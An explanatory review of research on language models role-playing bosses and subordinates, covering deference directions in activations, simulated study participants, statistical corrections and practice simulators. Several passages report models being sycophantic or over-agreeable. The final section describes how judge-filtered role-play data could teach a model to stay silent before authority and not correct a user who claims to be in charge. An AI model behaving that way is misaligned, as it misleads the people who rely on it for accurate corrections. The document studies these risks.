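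The strongest evidence of a cause comes from Kumar and Chopra, although they studied sources rather than bosses. They found one direction in the models' activations for deference to a "verified source" and another for deference to a user who claimed expertise, then removed each in turn. In Qwen3.5, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the user direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. Two other models showed a similar pattern.

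Kumar and Chopra also fitted a direction for authority in general. Adding it to prompts that mentioned no source made four of the five model families switch from right answers to wrong ones in 16 to 59% of cases. It had no reliable effect on the fifth, Gemma 4.

Their experiment is also a rare direct test of assistant training. They removed the direction that separates a model's default assistant manner from full role-play, and in Qwen3.5 this changed deference by less than half a point. In that model, at least, deference to a source doesn't seem to depend on sounding like an assistant. Deference to a boss may be different, because a "verified source" is only presented as correct, while a boss may also have the authority to decide.

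### From a worried parent to the World Bank

In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent roles. They chose 75 roles on five levels: individuals, communities, organisations, institutions, and nations or other very large actors. The roles included a worried parent, a hospital administrator and the president of the World Bank. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, using each of five versions of the role prompt, for a total of 90,000 answers per model.

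The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average for the two lowest levels from the average for the two highest. This gave a direction running from individual to institutional roles. In Qwen3-8B, it was almost the same as the direction along which the 75 roles differed most. That direction accounted for 53% of the variation between them. The middle level, which the researchers had left out of the calculation, fell between the lower and higher levels.

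Steering along this direction changed the models' answers somewhat. The researchers asked questions that invited a personal or local answer, and a judge model scored the replies from 1 (individual) to 5 (institutional). Llama 3.1 8B's average score rose from 2.0 to 3.2 and Qwen's from 2.2 to 2.7. When the researchers steered Llama towards individuals on broader questions, 42.5% of its replies broke down.

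When the models had no role, their activations were closest to those for organisations or institutions. On general questions about social policy, Qwen averaged 4.9 out of 5 without steering. This suggests that the default assistant tends to talk like an organisation, which could make a simulated employee sound like a policy report. But the 75 roles stayed in order even after the researchers removed the direction linked to the assistant manner, so assistant training hadn't made all roles alike. All the models were tuned, so the experiment can't show whether the ordering came from pretraining.

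Qin and colleagues designed the levels along this direction, from parents at the bottom to presidents at the top, around how many people a role represents and how far its decisions reach. They acknowledge that this scope is correlated with authority, but it isn't the same as rank. A worried parent isn't the World Bank president's subordinate, and nobody in the experiment gave orders to anyone else. Rank can also differ when scope is similar, as when a head chef is the boss of a sous chef in the same kitchen.

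To separate rank from scope, a researcher could compare a junior clerk at the World Bank with the owner of a corner shop who has two employees. The clerk works for a much larger institution, but only the owner manages anyone. If the model's activations for the owner resembled those for a head chef more than its activations for the clerk did, the model might have a direction for rank. The researcher could then steer a simulated employee along that direction, without changing the prompt, and check whether the employee said "I" less often and became harder for the boss to persuade. If only the pronouns changed, pronoun use and resistance to persuasion would probably have separate causes.

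## When can role-played hierarchies stand in for people in research?

A social scientist may not need to know why the word "manager" changes a model's behaviour, as long as it would change a person's behaviour in the same way. How close the match has to be depends on the purpose. Choosing which of ten experiments to run requires much less accuracy than estimating how often employees would obey an improper order.

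### The case for simulated participants

Simulated participants cost little, and a researcher can run the same meeting a hundred times, changing only the boss's title. In Stanford HAI's *Social science moves in silico*, Jacy Anthis proposes using them to test assumptions, run pilot studies and work out how many people a later experiment will need. Anthis is optimistic, but concedes that models often give answers that are biased, sycophantic or less varied than people's, and that they generalise poorly to new settings.

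A simulation can also stage abuses of power that an ethics board would forbid with human participants. Hullman and colleagues cite Austin Kozlowski and James Evans, who suggest that a model that has matched people in one setting could replace them in settings where human data can't be collected, such as riskier versions of the Stanford prison experiment. But researchers couldn't check these simulations against people, because the human experiments are forbidden. Safety training makes a mismatch more likely, because a model may refuse where a person would comply.

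The best evidence for simulation comes from ordinary survey experiments. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 of these experiments, with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. They described a hypothetical respondent to GPT-4, showed it the text from one version of an experiment and had it answer as that person would. The predicted effect was the difference between the average answers to two versions.

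These predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. An earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85. Memorization can't fully explain the accuracy, because the correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the time GPT-4's training data ended. The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, but still comparable to that of expert forecasters.

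Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology says that the predicted effects were about twice as big as the real ones, and that combining the model's forecasts with human ones worked better than using either alone. He repeats a warning by Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett about "illusions of understanding", in which a good forecast leads people to think they know why something happens. Ashokkumar and colleagues make the smaller claim that models can augment experiments, for example by helping researchers choose which treatments to test.

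GPT-4 is long out of date, and a newer model may forecast better. The larger problem for research on rank is that the people in these surveys mostly read something and answered questions about it, and none of them had to contradict a boss who could answer back.

### Simulated leaders and their advisers

A test with real hierarchies appeared on 30 November 2026. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated a foreign policy experiment by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues. In the original, 760 people decided alone, 406 groups decided as peers, and 365 groups had a leader who made the final decision after hearing from advisers. They faced three tasks:

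- choosing a response to an epidemic, with the outcomes described as lives saved or lives lost
- judging whether a military incident was deliberate, with the number of deaths varied
- rating a proposal that came from an adversary or from someone else

GPT-4o played each group member, using a persona built from a real participant's survey answers. The agents talked in a shared chat and then recorded their decisions privately. Zhu and colleagues took the median answer as the decision of a peer group and the leader's answer as the decision of a group with a leader.

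Changing the wording of a task moved human and simulated groups in the same direction in five of six comparisons. In four of the six, the results also agreed on statistical significance. The effects went in opposite directions only when leaders judged the adversary's proposal, where the simulated effect was significant and the human effect was not.

The score is encouraging but not strong evidence, because tossing a coin for each direction would match at least five out of six about 11% of the time. It is even weaker evidence about rank, because the comparisons test whether groups react to a description of lives lost, not whether leaders react differently from peers. In the human experiment, neither discussion among peers nor advice to a leader significantly reduced people's biases. A simulation in which rank made no difference could therefore have scored about as well.

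The simulation also failed to match people when Zhu and colleagues looked at which individuals the wording affected most. They checked 108 combinations of a treatment and a personal characteristic and found agreement in 84.3%, but in all of these neither people nor agents showed a significant effect. The simulation missed all six effects that were significant in people and produced 11 significant effects that people did not show. A researcher could not have relied on it to predict which advisers would stand up to a leader.

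Agents in the same group also differed less from one another than people did on two of the three tasks. But on the epidemic task, simulated groups with a leader disagreed slightly more than human ones (average variance 0.178 against 0.142). Researchers therefore have to check for a lack of variety in each task.

### Which checks are weak?

Hullman and colleagues reviewed the checks researchers use to justify treating simulated answers as human ones. They call these checks heuristic because each gives partial evidence that simulated and human answers match, but none can guarantee a match in the next study.

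Researchers commonly check whether simulations are believable by asking raters to score how convincing the transcripts are or to tell them from human ones. If raters can't tell a simulated boss from a real one, the boss's lines are plausible, but this doesn't show whether the same model would behave differently as a subordinate. In Zhao and Hawkins's politeness experiment, raters even preferred the models' replies, though the models hedged more than people do.

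Expert judgement has a similar weakness. The model was probably trained on much of the literature that a specialist in organisations has read, so its results can match the specialist's expectations without predicting anything new. Asking the agents for their reasons doesn't solve the problem, because a model's stated reasons often leave out things that affected its answer.

Hullman and colleagues then say that simulated answers could simply replace human ones only if the experiment, and others like it, were not in the model's training data. This is hard to establish for the largest commercial models, whose developers rarely publish that data. Of the 53 studies in a review by Anthis and colleagues, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared models with people on new scenarios.

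The model's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is studying. Suppose a simulation puts subordinates' deference rate 5 points too high and bosses' 5 points too low. The average error is zero, but the gap between them is 10 points too wide. High accuracy doesn't prevent this. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30% and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

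Supporters of simulation have tried to improve the agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, split each answer into three steps. The model first turns a participant's profile into a set of traits without seeing the task, then infers how someone with those traits would feel in the situation, and only then chooses a response. With all four models tested, this matched human results better overall than ordinary personas did. But both families of experiments came from well-known published papers, so they may have been in the models' training data.

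Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, instead trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, which improved the models' predictions for studies outside the training set. Hullman and colleagues accept that such changes can make simulations more useful, but object that even when simulations resemble people more closely, researchers still can't tell how wrong the next result will be.

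They therefore recommend two uses. In exploratory work, a researcher can simulate many designs and test only the promising ones on people. In work meant to confirm a hypothesis, the researcher should collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation statistically.

Simulations can fail even when used only for exploration. Suppose only 10 of 100 ideas about rank are true. At the worst rates that Hullman and colleagues report, a simulation would find effects for about 8 of the 10 true ideas and 75 of the 90 false ones. Of the 83 ideas that looked promising, about a tenth would be true, the same share as before the simulation. Ranking the ideas by the size of the simulated effect should work better than keeping every idea with a significant effect, and the strong correlation in Ashokkumar and colleagues' study supports doing so. Ranking would probably still work poorly for small effects,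 whose direction is the hardest to predict.

### Correcting a simulated rank gap

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, also consider models unreliable as substitutes for people and study how to use their predictions beside human data. The simplest correction adds the average human-minus-simulated error to the simulated result:

corrected gap = simulated gap + (human gap − simulated gap in the same scenarios)

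In an invented example, a researcher writes 550 short workplace disagreements to measure how much more often subordinates give way than bosses do. Running all 550 with people would cost too much, so the researcher runs a random 50 with both people and agents, and the other 500 with agents only.

In the 500 disagreements, the simulated rank gap averages 40 percentage points. In the 50, the gap averages 37 points for agents and 18 for people. The average error is 18 − 37 = −19 points, so the corrected gap is 40 − 19 = 21 points. This is a little above the 18 points from the human sample because the 50 disagreements happened to have slightly smaller simulated gaps than the rest.

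The correction removes a consistent exaggeration without any assumption that the model is accurate. It does need the 50 disagreements to be a fair sample of the whole set, and it can add noise as well as remove it. A more flexible version therefore gives the simulation a weight, λ:

corrected gap = human gap + λ × (simulated gap in the 500 − simulated gap in the 50)

With λ = 1 the estimate is again 21 points, with λ = 0.5 it is 19.5, and with λ = 0 the researcher ignores the simulation and reports 18. The next table shows the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance error in the final estimate. The assumed standard deviation across disagreements is 20 points for human gaps. For simulated gaps, it is 20 points in the first two rows and 40 in the third.

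| Relation of simulated gaps to human ones | Human sample alone | Correction with λ = 1 | Correction with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of 0.8 | 2.8 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 2.8 points | 3.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Simulated gap always exactly double | 2.8 points | 3.3 points | 0.9 points |

The last row matters because models tend to exaggerate. A simulation that doubles every human gap contains perfect information about those gaps, but the plain correction makes the estimate worse. Halving the simulation's weight makes it much better. No weight would help much in the middle row, because the agents' gaps barely track the human ones.

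Gains in practice have been small so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The combined data were as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, a gain of about 13%. Because participants cost money, a gain like this can be useful in a large study, but in a study of 100 people it would equal adding about 13 more.

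Zhu and colleagues tested corrections on the people in their experiment who decided alone. When they used a quarter of the human results, the average error was 0.086 for the human sample alone, 0.100 with the plain correction and 0.085 with a weight estimated from the data. That weight was typically only 0.11 or 0.12, so the simulation contributed little to the most accurate estimate.

Zhu and colleagues also drew human samples that over-represented certain kinds of people, the case where simulation might be expected to help most. The plain correction reduced the error in only 40.7% of 120,000 draws. They still see value in using simulation to choose which treatments to test, and their results support that use better than replacing any of the human sample.

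### Why convincing employees don't make a convincing office

The corrections above adjust individual numerical results, but a study of hierarchy is often about what happens between people. In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) argue that researchers too often put believable characters in a network, let them exchange messages and assume that a realistic society will result. A character can sound like a nurse or a mayor without making decisions the way one would.

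A simulated group could behave unlike a real one even if each agent accurately imitates an individual. In an invented example, each of five employees objects to a bad plan in 30% of meetings. If they decide independently, somebody objects in 83% of meetings. If the other four always copy the most senior employee, somebody objects in only 30%. Each employee objects equally often in both cases, so a study that checked the agents one at a time would miss the difference.

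Li and Tao also stress how much depends on things other than conversation, such as who sees which information, who acts first, what the rules allow and what happens to people who break them. In Borah's game, for instance, GPT-5's leader emptied the pool when the rules allowed it and kept the pool going when the rules capped what it could take. Li and Tao want researchers to record these conditions as part of the model. Otherwise a reader may think an agent's character caused a result that came from the order in which the agents acted.

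Their paper makes an argument but reports no experiment, and it doesn't show how often such choices change a result. Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) supply some evidence in *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*. They simulated teams of three to nine members with similar or mixed expertise and gave them four kinds of goal: generating ideas, choosing, negotiating and carrying out a plan. They ran every combination in three simulation frameworks, which made 96 settings with up to ten scenarios each. GPT-4.1 played the members, and another OpenAI model sorted each remark into one of 12 categories, such as giving an opinion or disagreeing.

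In all three frameworks, the agents mostly made suggestions, shared information and agreed. Disagreement, tension and antagonism were rare, and a goal that called for negotiation did little to increase them. Consensus rose steadily with team size only in the "Scripted" framework, which generates the whole conversation centrally.

The researchers conclude that simulators under-represent conflict. That is plausible, but they had no human groups do the same tasks, so nobody knows how much conflict was missing. They also filtered out personas that seemed unsuited to collaboration and asked for tasks that each team would naturally do together, which would make human groups friendlier too. None of the teams had assigned ranks. Still, a simulated office where hardly anyone disagrees is poorly suited to studying how bosses silence disagreement, unless the experimenter adds disagreement deliberately.

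### A simulated control room

One project built hierarchy into simulations of nuclear accidents. Safety engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how often operators will make mistakes, usually by giving each task its own probability of error. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach misses team failures, such as a junior operator keeping quiet because a senior one seems sure. They simulated the control rooms at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986.

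DeepSeek-V3.2 played all three agents in each crew, each at a different rank. In the Chernobyl crew, they were the deputy chief engineer Dyatlov, the shift foreman Akimov and the reactor operator Toptunov. Each role prompt described the person's knowledge, duties, authority and typical behaviour under stress, including any tendency to defer.

A run worked as follows:

1. The program announced the latest events in the plant, following the historical timeline.
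2. The agents spoke in order of rank, starting with the highest, and each saw everything said so far.
3. A moderator, also a language model, compared their behaviour with their roles and with the historical record. If an agent strayed, the moderator put a hidden correction in its prompt for the next round.
4. After the last round, a separate agent, also run on DeepSeek-V3.2, read the transcript and scored it on five measures.

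A run passed if it met every criterion that Xiao and colleagues drew from accounts of the accident. The table gives the criteria and the results for all runs with complete scores, 23 for Three Mile Island and 19 for Chernobyl.

| Measure | Three Mile Island, to pass | Three Mile Island, result | Chernobyl, to pass | Chernobyl, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to a correct diagnosis or action | 100–170 minutes | 130–140 minutes | Never | Never, in all 19 |
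| Incorrect procedures | 25–50% | 0–100% | 20% or less | 0–100% |
| Concerns suppressed | 90% or more | 100% | 90% or more | 100% |
| Commitment to a wrong diagnosis, from 0 to 10 | 3 or more | 3–8 | No criterion | 0–2 |
| Pressure passed down the ranks | No criterion | 11 of 23 runs | Yes | 19 of 19 runs |

Ten runs passed for each accident, which was 43.5% of the runs for one and 52.6% for the other. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that the delay in the successful Three Mile Island runs averaged 134.8 minutes, close to the real 138, and that in every Chernobyl run the pressure passed from Dyatlov through Akimov to Toptunov.

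The moderator makes both results hard to interpret. It was active in every run, and its job was to correct agents that recovered too early, reasoned better than the real crew or challenged a superior too assertively. In pilot runs without it, agents did all three. Xiao and colleagues compare the moderator to the unspoken norms of a real control room, but unlike those norms, it worked from knowledge of how the accident ended. The close match in timing shows that the moderator could keep the agents to the historical record, not that rank alone would have kept them quiet for over two hours.

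The test was also less demanding than pass rates near one half make it look. Runs failed only on the score for incorrect procedures, which ranged from 0 to 100% in both accidents, so whether a run passed depended entirely on that score. Xiao and colleagues consider the score unreliable, blame the scoring agent, and regard the pass rates as lower bounds on the simulation's accuracy.

The criteria for passing a run also left out the measure that matched history worst, which was whether pressure passed through both levels. Xiao and colleagues list this as the historical pattern at Three Mile Island, but it appeared at all in only about half of the runs. They argue that the crew there was less hierarchical, which may be true but doesn't fit their own benchmark.

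Xiao and colleagues validated guided transcripts against written accounts of two famous accidents, using the same model to play the crew and to judge the transcripts. They call this face validity. They didn't test whether the simulation could predict the behaviour of a crew that wasn't in the model's training data. DeepSeek's training data almost certainly included accounts of both accidents, and the agents had the operators' real names. The study also had no comparison crew of equal rank, so the speaking order or the model's usual agreeableness might have contributed to the 100% suppression, as well as rank.

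A more informative test would use an invented plant, switch the moderator off and let the lowest-ranked operator speak first in half the runs. Recordings of real crews in training simulators would make a better benchmark than accident reports, because they would include crews that spoke up in time. The framework may help instructors write training scenarios, but its numbers shouldn't go into an estimate of a reactor's safety until someone has done this.

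### How to run a study of rank

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether employees are less likely to point out an error when their boss makes it. In the simulation, a speaker agent states a wrong figure to a listener agent that has documents showing the right one. The researcher measures how often the listener objects.

**Before running any agents, the researcher should record which human experiment will serve as the benchmark**, the expected direction of the effect, and how close a match has to be, for example a gap within 5 points of the human one. Otherwise it is too easy to find a published result that the simulation happens to fit. People and agents should get the same text and the same scripted partner.

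The human sample has to be big enough to serve as a benchmark. If about half of listeners object, a study needs about 390 people per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10 percentage points, and about 1,570 to detect a gap of 5. Needing so many people makes simulation appealing, but it also means that a simulation's match with a study of 40 people is weak evidence.

**The scenarios should be unpublished.** They should be newer than the models' training data and shouldn't copy the plot of a well-known experiment. A good way to do this is to combine, say, ten workplaces, five kinds of error and four levels of seriousness into 200 scenarios. The researcher then draws two random samples, uses one to choose the prompts and keeps the other for the final comparison with people. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that used this method, which they note gives a fair estimate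 of accuracy across the whole set even if the model has memorised some scenarios.

**Vary one rank at a time, and include peers.** Four conditions are enough to separate the two roles:

| Condition | Speaker's prompt | Listener's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | You are colleagues | You are colleagues |
| Only the listener knows | You are colleagues | The speaker is your boss |
| Only the speaker knows | You are the listener's boss | You are colleagues |
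| Both know | You are the listener's boss | The speaker is your boss |

If objections fall as far in the second condition as in the fourth, the listener's own role explains the drop. If they fall in the third, the speaker is probably being more forceful. The speaker might also reveal its rank by mentioning that it is the boss, so some runs should use a fixed message instead of a live speaker. Repeating the study with the listener as the boss would show whether high rank makes people and agents more outspoken.

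**Studies should use several wordings and models.** The prompt must not dictate the result. If it says whose judgement takes precedence, as Barkett's did, an agent that gives way may only be following instructions. Muralidharan and colleagues looked for less obvious hints by comparing the full prompt with a minimal one and by replacing single words that might be suggestive. Their main set-up raised contributions in all four models under the standard prompt, but the increase was statistically clear in only two, so a study of one model might or might not have found a clear effect. The two pronoun experiments likewise produced conflicting results for Llama.

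The researcher should then remove job titles from the transcripts, so that the person or LLM judge deciding whether the listener objected doesn't know anyone's rank. "Are you sure about that figure?" may look bolder when the reader knows it was said to a boss. To check an LLM judge, human raters who haven't seen its labels should score a sample of transcripts from every condition.

Finally, the comparison should cover the average gap, the spread between individuals and the outcome for the group. If only the direction of the gaps matches, the simulation is still useful for choosing the next experiment. If the simulated gaps also rise and fall with the human gaps across scenarios, the researcher can use the human sample to correct the size of the simulated ones. If neither holds, the transcripts may still be worth studying as evidence of how models treat a boss, which matters to any company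 that plans to have models work under one.

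## What are the risks of training people or models on role-played hierarchies?

A researcher can check a simulated boss against human data before drawing conclusions from it. An employee who practices asking a simulated boss for more pay may not find out how realistic it was until they ask their real one. When a model is trained on such conversations, nobody checks how realistic they are unless the developers do.

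### How people practise

Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, built a coach called Trucey on GPT-4.1. It prepares employees to ask for a raise, a promotion or time off:

1. The user gets a situation, such as asking for time off after two months of bad relations with the boss.
2. The user answers questions about the supervisor's personality, and the program picks the closest profile.
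3. The coach gives advice a little at a time.
4. The coach plays the supervisor while the user rehearses.
5. The user comments on how realistic the supervisor was, and the coach adjusts.

Managers can also practise with simulated employees. *Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice tool that Amazon offers its managers for rehearsing difficult talks, such as annual reviews. The manager picks an employee profile, a personality (direct, conflict-avoiding or detail-oriented) and a reaction (defensive, withdrawn or distressed). A Claude model then plays the employee. Afterwards, the tool can suggest better wording and warn managers if they gave away a confidential rating.

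More than 40,000 managers used it in six months. Use peaked in the two weeks before review deadlines, at about four times the average rate. Half of the sessions lasted 135 seconds or less. Managers finished 36% of the practice conversations they began and asked for feedback after 23% of those, so about 8% of all the conversations led to feedback.

*Development and Evaluation of a “Speak-Up” Program for Patient Safety* lists reasons nurses keep quiet about dangers they have noticed, including fear of retaliation, fear of looking incompetent and a belief that nothing will change. Both that paper and *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* use virtual reality to practise speaking up. In a hypothetical exercise, a surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee and brushes off the nurse's first warning, so the nurse has to warn the surgeon again, more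 firmly. That is hard to learn if the simulated surgeon welcomes everything the nurse says.

### What the trials found

The clearest benefit comes from medicine. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills*, had 51 clinicians and students talk to an actor playing a cancer patient before and after half an hour of training. One group practised with a virtual patient and got automated feedback, while the other read about the same skills. Actors who didn't know which training each participant had received scored the conversations from 0 to 1. The practice group's scores improved by 0.09 more than the reading group's (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14).

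That trial can't show whether the practice or the feedback helped. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, separated the two by having 94 novice counsellors practise with simulated patients and giving only half of them feedback. The share of messages showing strong empathy fell by 9.6 percentage points in the group without feedback and rose by 5.4 points in the group with it. The rise was not significant, but the 15-point difference between the groups was.

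Louie and colleagues think the simulated patients partly caused the fall in empathy. The patients were prompted to resist advice, and both groups of counsellors learned to give less unwanted advice. But the patients didn't respond differently when counsellors showed empathy, so counsellors without feedback had little reason to keep showing it. The last patient was also less open about feelings, which may have contributed to the fall.

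The counsellors who practised without feedback also became more confident in skills such as asking questions, although their questions hadn't measurably improved. Nearly all participants rated the patients as authentic, so asking learners whether a character seems real would not have revealed the problem.

Other results are weaker. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, followed 50 medical students who all had the usual teaching. The 22 who could also practise with a simulated patient gained an estimated 4.4 points more in their exams than the others, but the confidence interval ran from −13.6 to 22.4, so the extra practice could have helped a lot, made no difference or lowered their scores. Wang and colleagues suggest the simulated patient may have been too easy to talk to.

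They also cite *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025), which compared an AI virtual patient with human actors. Among 378 students, both methods improved self-rated skills, but the actors did better.

In a workplace study of 267 people, Duddu and colleagues compared Trucey with ChatGPT and a plain handbook. On a five-point scale, fear of negotiating fell by 0.19 with Trucey and 0.10 with the handbook, and rose by 0.14 with ChatGPT. They call Trucey's advantage over ChatGPT significant, but their overall test of the three groups (H = 3.81) gives a p-value of about 0.15, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for the handbook's advantage in making people feel empowered is stronger (p of about 0.015). In a later paper, *AI-Mediated Negotiation* (2026), the team writes that it included the handbook only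 as a passive control.

None of these trials followed learners into a real encounter. They measured either performance with actors, simulated patients or examiners, or how people said they felt. It is therefore still unknown whether rehearsing with a simulated boss helps people get a raise from a real one.

### Simulated witnesses and real ones

A lawyer questioning a witness has the formal right to demand answers, but a hostile witness can make that right nearly useless. In *Reading Between The Lines*, Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built WitnessSim to let lawyers practise for depositions, where they question witnesses under oath before a trial.

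The program gives each witness six scores between 0 and 1: composure, knowledge, agreeableness, talkativeness, rigidity and preparation. A combative witness and a nervous one start with different scores. After each question, the program calculates

stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × sensitivity + 0.2 × leading

where pressure depends on certain words in the question, sensitivity on how closely it touches a sore subject, and leading is 1 if the question suggests its own answer and 0 otherwise. A leading question with a pressure of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.5 therefore has a stress of 0.65. The program adjusts the six scores and puts them in the model's prompt for the next answer. Without further pressure, the scores slowly return to their starting values.

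Vetticaden and colleagues based their tests on 300 real transcripts from opioid lawsuits. They first tried to push witnesses out of character. When they pressed cooperative witnesses to accept personal blame, 297 of 300 avoided a full admission.

Next, three lawyers compared four simulated answers with the four that the real witness had given, without knowing which were which. A junior lawyer found the simulated answers more plausible in 30% of cases and the real ones in 20%, and a senior litigator was also nearly evenly split. The third lawyer, who had worked on deposition simulators and knew what model-written text looks like, picked the real answers in 45 of 50 cases and called the rest ties.

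Four answers are also too few to show how a witness changes over a long session. To measure these changes, the researchers tracked directions in a model's activations that correspond to emotions. The simulated witnesses' emotions rose and fell somewhat in step with real witnesses' emotions (a correlation of 0.148), but more smoothly and within a narrower range. The researchers consider this measure exploratory, but if it is right, a lawyer who trains on WitnessSim will be less prepared for a witness who suddenly loses their temper.

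The simulated witnesses responded to questioning technique. Their answers averaged 176 words for open questions and 68 for high-pressure ones. With the recommended technique, combative witnesses eventually gave usable answers in 97.7% of cases, nearly always while remaining hostile. Vetticaden and colleagues count this as a success, but if the technique works noticeably less often on real hostile witnesses, the simulation could teach lawyers to expect too much of it. The study didn't test whether lawyers learned anything from the practice.

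### The boss who gives in

The same problem could arise with simulated bosses. Suppose an employee asks for a raise because their rent has gone up, and the simulated boss replies, "I completely understand, let's see what we can do." The employee may conclude that personal need is a good argument. A real boss might ask what the employee has achieved this year, and the employee would have no answer ready. Practicing with a boss who is always courteous could also leave the employee unprepared for ordinary interruptions, or lead them to mistake a busy manager for a hostile one.

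Models seem to be bad at playing a difficult boss. Duddu and colleagues set up Trucey's supervisor to be mean and resistant, but a classifier scored Trucey's messages 0.98 out of 1 for politeness. That score covers the coach's advice as well as the supervisor's lines. Of the 15 people the researchers interviewed, some found Trucey too "agreeable", and five wanted tougher scenarios or more resistance.

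Cross, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue in *ConvoDojo* that agreeable models remove the tension that learners need to practise handling. Their tool for managers therefore moves each conversation through fixed stages and tells the simulated employee to push back for a reason.

But most of the simulated bosses in Vijjini and colleagues' persuasion experiment held out against their subordinates. A boss who never yields would also be a bad teacher, since learners might decide that asking is pointless. One of Louie and colleagues' participants complained that a simulated patient seemed stuck "in a loop" of refusals. A simulated boss should accept good arguments more often than bad ones, and should do so about as often as real bosses do.

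No study has shown that practising with a lenient simulated boss harms employees. The counselling trial makes the risk plausible, because the counsellors seem to have adapted to whatever the patients reacted to. A direct test would have some employees practise with a lenient simulated boss and others with a realistic one, then have all of them negotiate with an experienced manager.

### When the character fades

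A simulated boss who starts out difficult may gradually drift away from that assigned manner, often towards the model's default one. The best recent measurements of drift come from simulated students with ADHD rather than simulated bosses.

Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both of which now have newer versions. Judge models rated how strongly the simulated student showed ADHD symptoms, from 0 to 54. In some conversations, the program sent private reminders to the model playing the student, starting after the eighth message. The last column shows how much each method slowed the drift from that point.

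| Reminder | First score | Last score | Drift slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| "Remember your persona", at fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| The whole persona again, at fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instruction about the specific behaviour that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% overstates how much of their character the students kept. They lost much of it before any reminder could take effect, and over the whole conversation the specific instructions reduced the drop by only about 61%. The model that wrote these instructions also had the scores for each item on the questionnaire that measured the outcome, so it could tailor the instructions to those items. Sending reminders only when the score had drifted worked no better overall than sending them at fixed times.

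Some of the drift may come from a change of subject, since a simulated student talking about dinner has fewer chances to seem distracted in class. In Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, the other speaker kept returning to situations such as lectures and group work, which reduced drift by up to 97%. In freer conversations, the simulated students' answers to a self-report questionnaire stayed stable while their behaviour changed. A developer therefore can't check for drift by asking a simulated boss whether it is still strict.

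If the same thing happens to bosses, a strict manager would become more accommodating during a long negotiation, and the learner might take this as a reward for persistence. The evidence on rank is less alarming so far, because the gap between bosses and subordinates in the persuasion experiment barely shrank as the conversations went on. Drift is also unlikely to matter much in a two-minute session at Amazon. It matters more in a long deposition, where WitnessSim may help to prevent it by updating the prompt before every answer.

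### How role-play becomes training data

Developers can also use role-played conversations to train models. They generate personas and situations, have agents act them out, score the transcripts and keep the best. They then train a model to produce the lines of one or both speakers. Some use the scores as a reward instead, so the model learns from its own attempts.

A 2024 project called Sotopia-π did this with Sotopia, the social simulation framework that Vijjini and colleagues used for their GPT models. GPT-4 acted out social situations and rated how well the characters achieved their goals. The researchers trained a much smaller Mistral model on highly rated conversations, first GPT-4's and then the small model's own. By GPT-4's ratings, the small model became about as good as GPT-4 at achieving social goals. It also became safer and kept its general knowledge. But GPT-4 gave the trained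 model higher ratings than people did, so some of the apparent gain came from learning to produce conversations that GPT-4 rated highly. The models are long out of date, but any project that uses one model to choose another's training data could have the same problem.

A judge's preferences could affect what a model learns about rank. In an invented example, a developer simulates 1,000 meetings in which the boss gives a wrong figure, and the subordinate objects in 300 of them. Nobody has told the judge to favour bosses, but it prefers meetings that end in agreement, so it keeps 80% of those without an objection and 40% of those with one. That leaves 560 meetings without an objection and 120 with one, so the share with an objection falls from 30% to about 18%.

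A model trained on those meetings might learn to keep quiet when it plays a subordinate. This would be a fault in a simulated employee, and it could be worse if the habit spread beyond role-play. An assistant takes instructions from users much as an employee does from a boss, so it might become less willing to correct a user who claims to be in charge.

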